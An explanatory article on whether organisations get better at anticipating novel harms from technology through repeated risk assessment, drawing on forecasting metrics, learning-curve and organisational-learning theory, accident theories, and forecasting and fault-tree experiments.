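# Do organisations get better at anticipating harms from new technology by assessing risk repeatedly?

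## What it means to get better at anticipating harm

Risk assessment is a structured attempt to list what could go wrong with an activity and to judge how likely and severe each possibility is. Chemical companies, aviation authorities, nuclear operators and drug regulators have practised it for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish risk reports about their own models. Most of these organisations assess the same technology many times, at each new product, licence or release. People often assume that this repetition makes organisations better at anticipating harm, but testing that assumption requires a definition of "better".

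Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The Society for Risk Analysis (2018), the field's professional body, defines risk assessment more broadly, as a systematic process for understanding, expressing and evaluating risk "with the available knowledge". That knowledge may be incomplete, so an assessment that is careful by the standards of its day can still omit what later goes wrong.

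A family that buys an electric bicycle does a small risk assessment if it lists theft, a fall on a wet road and a flat battery far from home, and weighs how likely and how bad each would be. If the battery then catches fire while charging overnight, and the family has never had such a fire, this is a novel harm, meaning a kind that the assessor has neither experienced nor listed before. Anticipating a harm means identifying it before it occurs, early enough to act on it. The family would have anticipated the fire if they had read about battery fires in the week of the purchase and moved the charger to the shed, but not if they first thought of the danger when they smelled smoke.

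Whether a harm is novel in this sense depends on who is assessing it. Firefighters know about battery fires even if the family does not. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach inside, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Some harms that surprise one organisation are therefore familiar to another, so an organisation can sometimes get better at anticipating harm just by asking others.

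### Three separate abilities

After a fall on wet leaves, the family can fit tyres with more grip to prevent a known harm from recurring. It can look up local crime figures and replace a vague worry about theft with an estimate of 5% a year, which improves its estimate of how likely a listed harm is. Or it can think of the battery fire, which was missing from its list of harms.

These abilities require different things. An organisation that wants to prevent a repeat accident already knows what to look for, but it has to remember the event and consistently keep the remedy in place. Estimating the probability of a listed harm requires data, or at least comparable cases. Someone looking for a harm missing from the list has no past accident or frequency to work from. An organisation can therefore have a falling accident rate and estimate probabilities well while being no better than a beginner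 at spotting new kinds of harm.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents from the 1970s, argued that no finite list could cover the infinite number of possible accidents, and that the dangerous scenarios are the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that lists are incomplete but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. They proposed adding a category called "other" to every list and estimating its probability like any other, starting from the fact that no scenario in the category has happened yet. Assessors then have to acknowledge how much they may have missed, but the category does little to help them identify the missing scenarios, which engineers need to know before they can design a safeguard such as a valve.

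### Measures of improvement

The hit rate is the share of actual harms that somebody identified beforehand. A false alarm is a predicted harm that did not occur, excluding harms that were successfully prevented. Lead time is the time between the warning and the harm. All three are easiest to measure where events are frequent and records are long, as with American tornado warnings.

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, tracked warnings from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes with a warning before they began rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011, then dropped to 50% by 2016. In 2012 the Weather Service shortened its standard warnings and apparently began to put more weight on avoiding false alarms, and both the hit rate and the proportion of false alarms fell. Signal detection theory, which Brooks and Correia used, separates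 the quality of a warning system from the threshold at which it issues a warning. A lower threshold catches more tornadoes but produces more false alarms, with no gain in skill. The drop in the hit rate therefore doesn't mean that forecasters became less skilled. Any one measure alone would give a misleading picture of the service's progress. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (2025), the service met its false-alarm goal in 9 of 12 years but consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time.

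Average lead time can rise even when warnings come no earlier. Until 2007, the official average counted every tornado without an advance warning as a lead time of zero. That average rose for years entirely because forecasters warned of more tornadoes in advance. Brooks and Correia found that the mean lead time of the advance warnings themselves stayed near 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011.

Assessments that state probabilities can be measured in two further ways. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose three teams each judge the same ten possible harms, and two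 of the harms occur.

| Team | Forecasts | What happened | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all ten | Two of the ten occurred | Yes | 0.16 |
| B | 40% for five, 0% for the other five | Both harms were among the five given 40% | Yes | 0.12 |
| C | 0% for all ten | Two of the ten occurred | No | 0.20 |

Team A's score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16. Teams A and B are equally well calibrated, but only B could tell an owner where to spend money on safeguards, and the Brier score reflects this difference.

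The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than their real opinion. A confident wrong forecast adds more to the score than a hesitant one, so forecasters cannot expect to gain by overstating their confidence. His original version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0, where 0 is perfect, to 2, twice the modern scale for events with two outcomes. In his example, rain fell on three of ten occasions and the forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. In another series of 85 forecasts, rain fell on only about half of the occasions to which the forecaster had given a probability of 80% or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale, which requires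 a record of the stated probabilities and the outcomes.

Brier scores from different periods can't be compared directly, because they depend partly on how often the event happens, which the forecaster doesn't control. NOAA, the American weather and oceans agency, warns of this in slides on forecast verification. If one in a hundred possible harms occurs, a team that forecasts 1% every time scores about 0.01 without any insight into which harms will occur. A skill score corrects for this by measuring the improvement over a simple reference forecast. With team A as the reference, team B's skill score is 1 − 0.12/0.16, or 25%.

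Neither calibration nor the Brier score covers a harm that nobody listed, because nobody gave it a probability. An organisation could improve its Brier score every year and still fail to anticipate any novel harm. Those harms would affect the score only if the organisation also forecast the probability of an "other" category.

### Longer reports and longer lists

A long risk report may reflect better foresight, but it may also result from copied passages, new disclosure rules or cautious lawyers. In its 2018 annual filing, the American retailer Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores described its risks in 11,844 words over 19 pages but used none of the common terms for a pandemic, two years before one closed shops across the world.

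Adding entries to a risk assessment raises the chance that one of them will match a later event, but it also produces more false alarms. An unranked list of two hundred risks gives readers little help in deciding what to prevent. A vague entry such as "misuse by third parties" fits almost any later abuse of a product, so a generous scorer can credit an organisation with foresight it never had. A fair test needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how specific an entry must be to count as a match.

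Many assessments cannot be scored. Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2025, observed that qualitative assessments generally end in adjectives such as "small". An organisation that calls a risk small can defend the word whether or not the harm occurs. A list of anticipated harms has improved if its new entries include harms that later occur, or would have occurred without action, and appear early enough for someone to act.

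### Why improvement is hard to measure

When people act on a warning, they may prevent the event that would have shown it was right. An organisation that acts on its warnings can therefore score worse than one that ignores them, even if both anticipate harm equally well. Suppose ten novel harms are coming and an organisation identifies five of them. If it does nothing, all ten occur and its hit rate (the share of actual harms it had identified) is 50%. If it prevents four of the five, six harms occur, including one it had identified, and its measured hit rate is 17%. The four prevented harms may even look like false alarms.

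Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug in software that stored years as two digits, and few serious failures followed on 1 January 2000. That could be because the repairs worked or because the danger was exaggerated. The European Environment Agency looked for false alarms to include alongside its historical studies of neglected hazards, but found none strong enough. edie reported in *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* that Y2K was among the candidates for later examination.

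Hansen and Tickner continued the search on behalf of the same agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collecting 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist. Four cases qualified, including the American swine flu scare of 1976 and the restrictions on saccharin. About a third of the 88 were real risks. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but a federal research programme found damage to high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. Unlike a count of disasters, this kind of direct evidence can distinguish prevention from a false alarm.

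However, four out of 88 is not a general rate of false alarms, because Hansen and Tickner excluded scares on which no regulator acted. These scares, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, are false alarms in the ordinary sense. Roughly another third of their cases remained unresolved.

Part of that uncertainty arises because some harms take years to appear. Hansen and Tickner placed mobile phones among the unresolved cases in 2013 because most of the reassuring evidence covered less than ten years of use, and many chronic diseases take longer to develop. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after exposure. An organisation that reviews such a hazard annually may complete thirty assessments before it can check any of them against an outcome, and the original assessors may have retired by then. In the European Environment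 Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), experts dealt with such delays by working backwards, dating the early warnings about each hazard and tracing how people used them. That approach can measure lead times but not the rate of false alarms, because the search began with hazards that had proved real.

Small numbers would remain a problem even with perfect records. Suppose that an organisation's hit rate for novel harms really rises from 30% to 50%. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of cases needed to detect a difference between two proportions. The usual settings are 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change that is real, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of announcing a change where none exists. The average of the two hit rates is 40%, so the number of harms needed in each period is:

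n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.842 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93

At two novel harms a year, each period would last about 46 years. A smaller rise, from 30% to 40%, would need about 356 harms per period, or 178 years. A rise from 30% to 80% would still need about 14 harms per period, or seven years. The Weather Service issues about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, which is enough to detect changes in its performance from one year to the next. A single organisation will rarely record enough novel harms to show whether it has improved, so researchers have to pool data from several organisations or study more frequent events, such as forecasts that they can score.

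A record without harm is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule of three: if an event has not happened in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This limit is the probability p at which n trials in a row would have a 5% chance of passing without the event, or (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. After 30 product releases without harm, the harm rate per release could still be as high as about 10%. A true rate of 5% would produce such a run about one time in five. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 releases without harm.

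*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using the limit as a best estimate. Standard formulas that assume no prior knowledge give different estimates depending on their starting assumption. After 30 clean releases, the average harm rate is 3.1% with a uniform prior and 1.6% with the Jeffreys prior, both of which are common. The paper recommends using all the available information instead, which for a new technology might include laboratory tests, near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and the record of similar products. The rule of three also assumes that every trial carries the same risk, so 30 clean releases of earlier versions are weak evidence about the next one if it can do things that they could not.

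## Theories of when repetition teaches and when it misleads

### The learning curve

Some of the clearest evidence that repetition teaches comes from aircraft factories. In the 1930s and again during the Second World War, researchers found that the labour needed to build an airframe fell as a factory built more of them. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, reported that the same pattern fits production costs reasonably well for many products, firms and countries. The usual formula for this learning curve is:

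y = a·x^(−b)

Here x is the number of times an organisation has done the task, and y is the cost or number of errors on the latest attempt. The constant a is the value of y on the first attempt, and b determines how quickly performance improves. Each doubling of x multiplies y by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, y falls by about 20% per doubling.

A team that made 100 errors in its first assessment would make 80 in its second, 64 in its fourth, 51 in its eighth, 41 in its sixteenth and 33 in its thirty-second. Errors fall by 20 between the first and second assessments, but by only about eight between the sixteenth and the thirty-second. Halving the errors takes almost nine times the experience, so an organisation with a long history may still be learning even if its results barely change from year to year.

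The formula assumes a stable task and visible errors. An aircraft factory repeats nearly the same job and knows how many hours each airframe took. A team that assesses a new technology may face a different product each time, and it cannot know at the time whether it has missed a harm. Learning rates also vary widely between industries, products and periods, so a value of b from aircraft production is a poor guide to learning in risk assessment. Preventing a known harm from recurring is the ability most like factory work, because the task stays much the same and failures are usually obvious.

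### Kind and wicked learning environments

In a kind learning environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the judgements people made, whereas in a wicked one it is poor, misleading or missing. The psychologist Robin Hogarth illustrated wicked environments with the story of a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who had a reputation for diagnosing typhoid very early. The physician felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid. He was invariably right, because he was carrying the infection from patient to patient on his hands, and each new case must have increased his confidence.

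*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the distinction more precise by separating the setting where people learn something from the setting where they apply it. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. The paper's main example is a manager who hires people based on a test. The last column below extends the scheme to risk assessment.

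| Mismatch | In hiring | In risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Some evidence is missing | The manager never sees how rejected candidates would have performed | Assessors hear only about the harms that users report |
| The cases have changed | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager has not noticed | Assessors apply an old product's safety record to a new one |
| The judgement affects the outcome | New staff get excellent mentors, who improve their performance | A warning leads to a safeguard that prevents the harm |

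More repetition reduces random error but may leave these mismatches in place. A company that collects complaints only from its customers won't learn about harm to bystanders by collecting more of those complaints. A changing environment is not necessarily wicked, because people can learn a pattern of change, such as the seasons, if their past experience includes it.

Hogarth and Soyer had also tried creating kind environments artificially. They let people experience simulated outcomes one after another, and the participants then gave fairly accurate answers to probability problems that people typically get wrong. Simulation could therefore help assessors estimate the probability of a listed harm, provided the simulation includes that harm.

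Daniel Kahneman ran experiments that exposed flaws in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with rapid and unambiguous feedback, to learn them. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions and can sometimes detect a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. Stock pickers do not meet the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information.

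An expert may meet both conditions for one part of a job and fail them for another. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Similarly, a safety team with an excellent record of predicting electric shocks may have no special skill in predicting how a product will change its users' habits. The team's confidence is a poor guide to the limits of its skill. Kahneman and Klein noted that people often feel confident because their information is consistent, even when it is flimsy and repetitive. A team could therefore become confident because its risk assessments agree, even if they were copied from one another.

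Statistical formulas can outperform experts when the available cues predict outcomes only weakly. Kahneman and Klein cited a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better than clinicians in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in eight. But a formula requires an adequate list of variables, a large set of similar cases and reasonably stable conditions. Those requirements can realistically be met for some listed harms but not for novel ones.

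### How organisations learn the wrong lesson

Levitt and March argued that organisations learn by turning conclusions about the past into routines, such as rules, forms and standard procedures. They called it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misunderstood which actions produced which outcomes. This mistake is easy to make when harms are rare. If a harm has a 5% chance of occurring each year, an organisation with a useless assessment has a 60% chance of avoiding it for ten years. Its managers could then point to a decade of apparent success. They may also overestimate their control over risk, because companies promote people with successful records and some of that success was luck.

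An organisation can also become so good at an inferior method that it never practises a better one enough to benefit from it. Levitt and March called this a competency trap. Suppose a team can complete its usual hazard checklist in a day. Interviews with users would eventually reveal more, but the first set takes three weeks and produces little because nobody knows what to ask. The team goes back to the checklist and gets faster at it, which makes the interviews look worse. The trap is less likely if people learn the new method quickly or if it is clearly much better than the old one.

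In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) described a related problem, the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. People who avoid whatever has gone badly stop collecting information about it. Denrell explained in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that they correct their overestimates, because they keep using options they think are good, but not their underestimates.

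For example, suppose an annual workshop with outside critics would reveal an important hazard in half of all years. If many companies try it and each drops it after one fruitless year, half will quit after the first year and never find out that it was worth keeping. A useless workshop that happened to impress people in its first year would eventually lose its reputation, because the companies would keep using it and see its later results. Denrell extended the theory to cases where people use a disappointing option less often without abandoning it. The same process can preserve false alarms about a technology, since an organisation that avoids it after one accident gets no evidence that it is safer than it seemed.

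### Learning from rare events

Serious accidents are rare enough that an organisation may have only one to learn from, or none. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), March, Sproull and Tamuz examined how organisations interpret such events. People need to agree on what happened to act together, but they can agree on a wrong explanation. The methods March and colleagues observed did not guarantee valid knowledge or better performance.

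Levitt and March discussed two ways of getting more from limited experience. An organisation can study many aspects of each event and different people's interpretations of it, or it can simulate events that did not happen. They pointed out that an imagined accident can be easier to discuss than a real one, because nobody is trying to avoid blame or legal liability for it. However, the people who imagine it may get important details wrong.

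Organisations can also learn from other organisations' experience, which gives them a larger sample but helps less if everyone has learned from the same source. If four companies copy a hazard estimate from a fifth, the five matching estimates are only one piece of evidence. Levitt and March warned that part of what an organisation hears from others is likely to be its own earlier beliefs repeated back to it. They cited a Hans Christian Andersen tale in which a hen loses one feather and the gossip returns to the henhouse as a report of five dead hens.

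There is also a mathematical limit on what past incidents can reveal about unfamiliar ones. Suppose that incidents occur independently and that the probability of each kind stays fixed. The missing mass is the probability that the next incident will be of a kind that has never occurred. A standard way to estimate it, the Good–Turing estimator, divides the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once by the total number of incidents. If four kinds have each occurred exactly once among 100 incidents, the estimate is 4%.

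That estimate may be off by only a few percentage points and still be ten times too high, for instance if the true figure is 0.4%. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can guarantee a small relative error for every possible distribution. To get that guarantee, analysts must assume something about how the probabilities of rare and common events are related. An organisation therefore cannot rely on its incident records alone to estimate the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed.

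### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Learning also takes time, and a technology may become harder to change while people are learning about it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify or design controls. By the time the harms are clear, factories, laws and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission from the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

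Competency traps are one reason technologies become entrenched. Levitt and March gave the petrol engine and the standard typewriter keyboard as examples of technologies that may persist because people have so much experience with them.

Repeated assessment can therefore produce a better list of hazards each year and still come too late. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem. He recommended choosing technologies that people could correct cheaply once they found a mistake, and keeping alternatives available. For example, a city that rents ten electric buses for a year can change its plans more easily than one that replaces its entire fleet. This approach makes failing to anticipate a harm less serious, but it may mean giving up some of the benefits of rapid adoption.

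### The case for repetition

Repeated assessment can still be useful despite these arguments. Levitt and March concluded that organisations do learn, and that learning should be compared with other imperfect ways of making decisions, such as bargaining. Routines can preserve a lesson after everyone who learned it has left, so a new engineer can use a hazard list without having experienced the accidents behind it. Repetition also gives people a shared vocabulary. If two sites use the same definition of a "battery overheating event", they can combine their records and find a pattern that neither set would show alone.

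Regular assessment can also draw attention to weak signals, small or ambiguous signs of a developing problem. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, organisations investigate accidents in great detail but have few to investigate. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes how they also look for warning signs in near accidents. In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) argued that many disasters happened because organisations ignored earlier incidents or failed to learn from them, and proposed incident learning systems.

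The variety of past events may matter as much as their number. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, found that specialist airlines learned more when their past accidents and incidents had varied causes. Near misses can mislead if people treat them as proof that the safeguards work or gradually come to see warning signs as normal.

Repetition could even help people notice novel harms, because an expert who knows what is normal can more easily recognise an anomaly. Kahneman and Klein described physicians who realise that a case fits no familiar category and start deliberately searching for the diagnosis. Such expertise is most useful when a new harm produces early signs that look different from ordinary operation. It helps less if the first visible sign is the disaster itself, or if the technology is so new that nobody knows what normal looks like.

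Some methods aim to improve the search for unlisted harms directly. In Klein's premortem, a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down the reasons. A facilitator then collects reasons from each person, starting with the leader, which makes it easier for others to voice doubts. A team can do this on its first project, so the benefit, if any, may not depend on how many assessments the team has completed.

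### High-reliability theory and normal accident theory

Two groups of researchers disagreed about how far organisations can learn to avoid accidents with dangerous technologies. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that some systems have so many interacting parts that nobody can foresee every combination of failures. If the parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that a problem in one quickly affects others, operators have too little time to understand and stop it. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because he considered them inevitable, even if rare.

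Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers developed high-reliability theory to explain why some organisations, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers, had few accidents despite obvious dangers. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarises the features that supporters of this theory emphasise. Staff in these organisations look constantly for signs of failure, resist simple explanations and prepare to recover from surprises. Managers defer to people with relevant experience, and frontline workers may depart from a rule if following it would be dangerous.

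The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. Supporters of high-reliability theory expect backup systems, frequent drills and trial-and-error learning to improve safety. Perrow's theory suggests that backups add complexity, that staff cannot rehearse an accident nobody has imagined, and that blame and faulty reporting distort the lessons of past accidents.

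Sagan found a long series of near misses behind the arsenal's apparently good record. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors before an officer stopped them.

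Sagan thought the evidence favoured normal accident theory. Leveson and colleagues replied that the same near misses could show either how lucky the United States had been or how well its safeguards worked. They also pointed out that Perrow classified nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and commercial aircraft had very low accident rates. He also placed manufacturing in the safest group, although many oil refineries and chemical plants had high accident rates. Perrow acknowledged that he might have inferred how complex some systems were from how often they failed.

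Leveson and colleagues also questioned the evidence for high-reliability theory. Air traffic control is safe partly because engineers designed it to be loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct mistakes. The research on aircraft carriers took place in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert flights. These examples therefore do not show that a good safety culture can overcome tight coupling.

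The dispute matters for repeated risk assessment because design affects what people can learn. A loosely coupled system gives operators time to notice and correct an error before anyone gets hurt, so they can learn from small failures. Engineers may also be able to remove a hazard, for instance by replacing a flammable material with one that does not burn. They then no longer need to foresee every combination of failures that could have ignited the original material.

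### How much a clean record should count

An organisation can use Bayesian statistics to calculate how much it should learn from rounds without harm. The analyst starts with a prior, meaning beliefs about the harm rate before seeing the record, and updates it with each result. A Beta distribution is a convenient prior because its two numbers act like counts of earlier rounds with and without harm. A Beta(1, 9) prior is like having already seen one harmful round and nine harmless ones, so its mean harm rate is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

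Each uneventful round adds one to the second number, so after n of them the mean is 1/(10 + n). Twenty uneventful rounds reduce it to 1/30, or 3.3%. This calculation assumes that every round is equally informative about the next. If the technology has changed so much that only a quarter of each round's evidence carries over, 20 rounds count as five, and the mean is 1/15, or 6.7%.

| Evidence | Distribution | Mean harm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
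|---|---|---|---|
| No rounds yet | Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 39% |
| 20 uneventful rounds at full weight | Beta(1, 29) | 3.3% | 5% |
| 20 uneventful rounds at quarter weight | Beta(1, 14) | 6.7% | 23% |

An organisation that ignored the change would underestimate the average harm rate by half. It would also put the chance of a harm rate above 10% at about one in twenty, when the discounted evidence supports almost one in four. If each uneventful round counted at a quarter weight, it would need 80 of them to bring the estimated average down to 3.3%.

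The effect is much larger if every new version changes this much. The latest round then counts as a quarter of a round for the next version, the one before it as a sixteenth, and so on. No matter how many rounds there are, the total never exceeds a third of a round, and the mean never falls below 9.7%. Under those assumptions, an organisation could complete a thousand assessments without harm and learn almost nothing about the risk of its next product.

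Choosing a quarter means judging how similar the old and new technologies are, which an uneventful record alone cannot show. Engineers might base the figure on tests of both versions, or on how well earlier records predicted later failures. The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm, and the result applies only to the harm the analyst chose to count.

### Predictions that evidence can test

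If learning-curve theory applies to risk assessment, people should improve quickly at first and then more slowly when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn the outcomes. The clearest gains should appear in scored forecasts and in the prevention of familiar accidents. Without feedback, practice should increase people's confidence more than their accuracy. An organisation that moves to a very different technology should lose some of its advantage over a beginner.

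The theories disagree more sharply about novel harms. If experience mainly strengthens existing routines, the share of novel harms an organisation anticipates should barely rise as it completes more assessments. New methods, outside critics and other organisations' records should help more. If experience teaches people to recognise anomalies, experienced teams should identify more novel harms than beginners do, without a matching increase in false alarms. Comparisons need to account for how many harms each team lists.

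Long periods without an accident provide another test. High-reliability theory implies that good organisations will keep reporting and investigating small failures then. Superstitious learning would lead people to relax, report fewer problems and put more trust in whatever safeguards happened to be in place. Researchers can test Collingridge's dilemma by recording when an organisation first identified each harm and what it changed in response. If he was right, harms identified later should lead to fewer design changes, even when the evidence for them is stronger.

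## Experiments on forecasting and spotting hazards

In an experiment, researchers decide who gets training, teammates or a new tool, so they can separate the effects of that help from the effects of talent and effort. The largest experiments on forecasting took place within a tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, also ran randomised trials on its own volunteers.

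### Training and teamwork

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the tournament. The volunteers, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They could change their forecasts until each question closed.

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined teams of up to 25 who shared information on a website. Each of these arrangements had three groups, which received no training, scenario training or probability training. The training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to consider more possible futures. Probability training taught them to start from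 how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence.

The scores below use Brier's original scale of 0 to 2 and cover forecasts made midway through questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Year and arrangement | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 |
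| Year 1, in a team | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.32 | 0.28 |

In year 1, people who had probability training and worked in a team had a quarter less error than untrained people working alone. Teamwork helped more than training. Training and teamwork each improved calibration in at least one of the two years, but forecasters generally remained overconfident. Forecasts of 100% made early in the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time.

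The benefits of training lasted through each season of eight to ten months. Over the project's four tournaments, probability training reduced individual forecasters' Brier scores by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. The project revised the course each year, and returning forecasters stayed in the same experimental condition, so these figures do not show how long one session would help without a refresher.

The project also put its 60 best forecasters from year 1 into elite teams. Their score midway through questions in year 2 was 0.19, about half that of untrained people working alone. Luck alone probably doesn't explain this, because the results of people who had just been lucky in year 1 should have fallen back towards the average. But this comparison was not randomised, and these "superforecasters" also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. It is therefore hard to tell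 how much of their accuracy came from talent, effort or working together.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found that differences in skill between people were fairly stable over time. People with greater cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness tended to do better. An organisation might therefore improve its forecasts by choosing different forecasters, and lose that improvement when they leave.

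### Experience without training

Because many people came back each year, the project could also compare returning forecasters with newcomers. The table shows average Brier scores for people working alone.

| Year and training | Newcomers | Returning forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2, no training | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Year 2, probability training | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Year 3, no training | 0.33 | 0.36 |
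| Year 3, probability training | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Previous experience in the tournament did not significantly improve forecasters' scores. In both years, newcomers given an hour of training scored better than untrained people who had already forecast for at least a season.

This is one of the most direct tests of whether repetition improves judgement, but it has weaknesses. People chose whether to return, and the project had moved some of its best forecasters into the elite teams. Some of the year 3 newcomers had come from rival teams in the same tournament, so they were not beginners. The groups were also fairly small, with 44 to 153 people each.

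Practice may help when people concentrate on fewer questions. In the first three years, forecasters who made more forecasts per question were more accurate. Both trained and untrained forecasters also improved during each season. But neither result shows that practice made forecasters more accurate, because frequent updaters may have been more diligent, and people who update a forecast can use the latest news.

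The forecasters had unusually good feedback. Questions were resolved with a definite answer after 102 days on average, and people could see their Brier scores and a leaderboard. Mellers and colleagues compared them with weather forecasters, bridge players and racetrack bettors, who also receive clear feedback and are well calibrated. Such feedback fits the conditions for expertise that Kahneman and Klein described. But every group in the tournament received feedback, so the experiment could not measure how much the feedback helped. Returning forecasters had received it for at least a season and still did no better than newcomers, which suggests that clear feedback does not guarantee improvement.

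### A surprise in the South China Sea question

One question in year 1 was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, based on how often such events had happened, and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.

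Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. These scores are equivalent to constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%. People can therefore use a sound method and still give a low probability to something that happens, though one event doesn't show that training was harmful.

The forecasters answered questions that someone else had written, so they already knew what to look for. They earned no points for thinking of events that were not on the list.

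From year 3, the training also encouraged people to consider wildcards and accidents. In year 4, trained forecasters recorded which principles they had used. Forecasts that drew on comparisons with similar past events were more accurate, while those that considered wildcards were not significantly more or less accurate. Forecasters chose which principles to use, so the difference could partly reflect the questions they used them on.

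### Missing branches in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that fails to start. They gave different groups of people different versions of the tree and asked them to estimate how often each branch would account for the failure.

People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. If they had noticed what was missing, they should have counted those causes under "all other problems" and attributed about 47% of failures to it, but they attributed only 14%. Experienced car mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

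*Fault Trees* also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two, while adding detail had only small effects. A team that lists "data theft by staff" and "data theft by outsiders" separately might therefore give data theft more weight than a team that lists it once.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people fail to notice branches missing from a fault tree. People might judge causes by how easily they come to mind, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The experiment found that judging causes by how easily they come to mind was a broad source of error, and that uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to sometimes made the problem worse.

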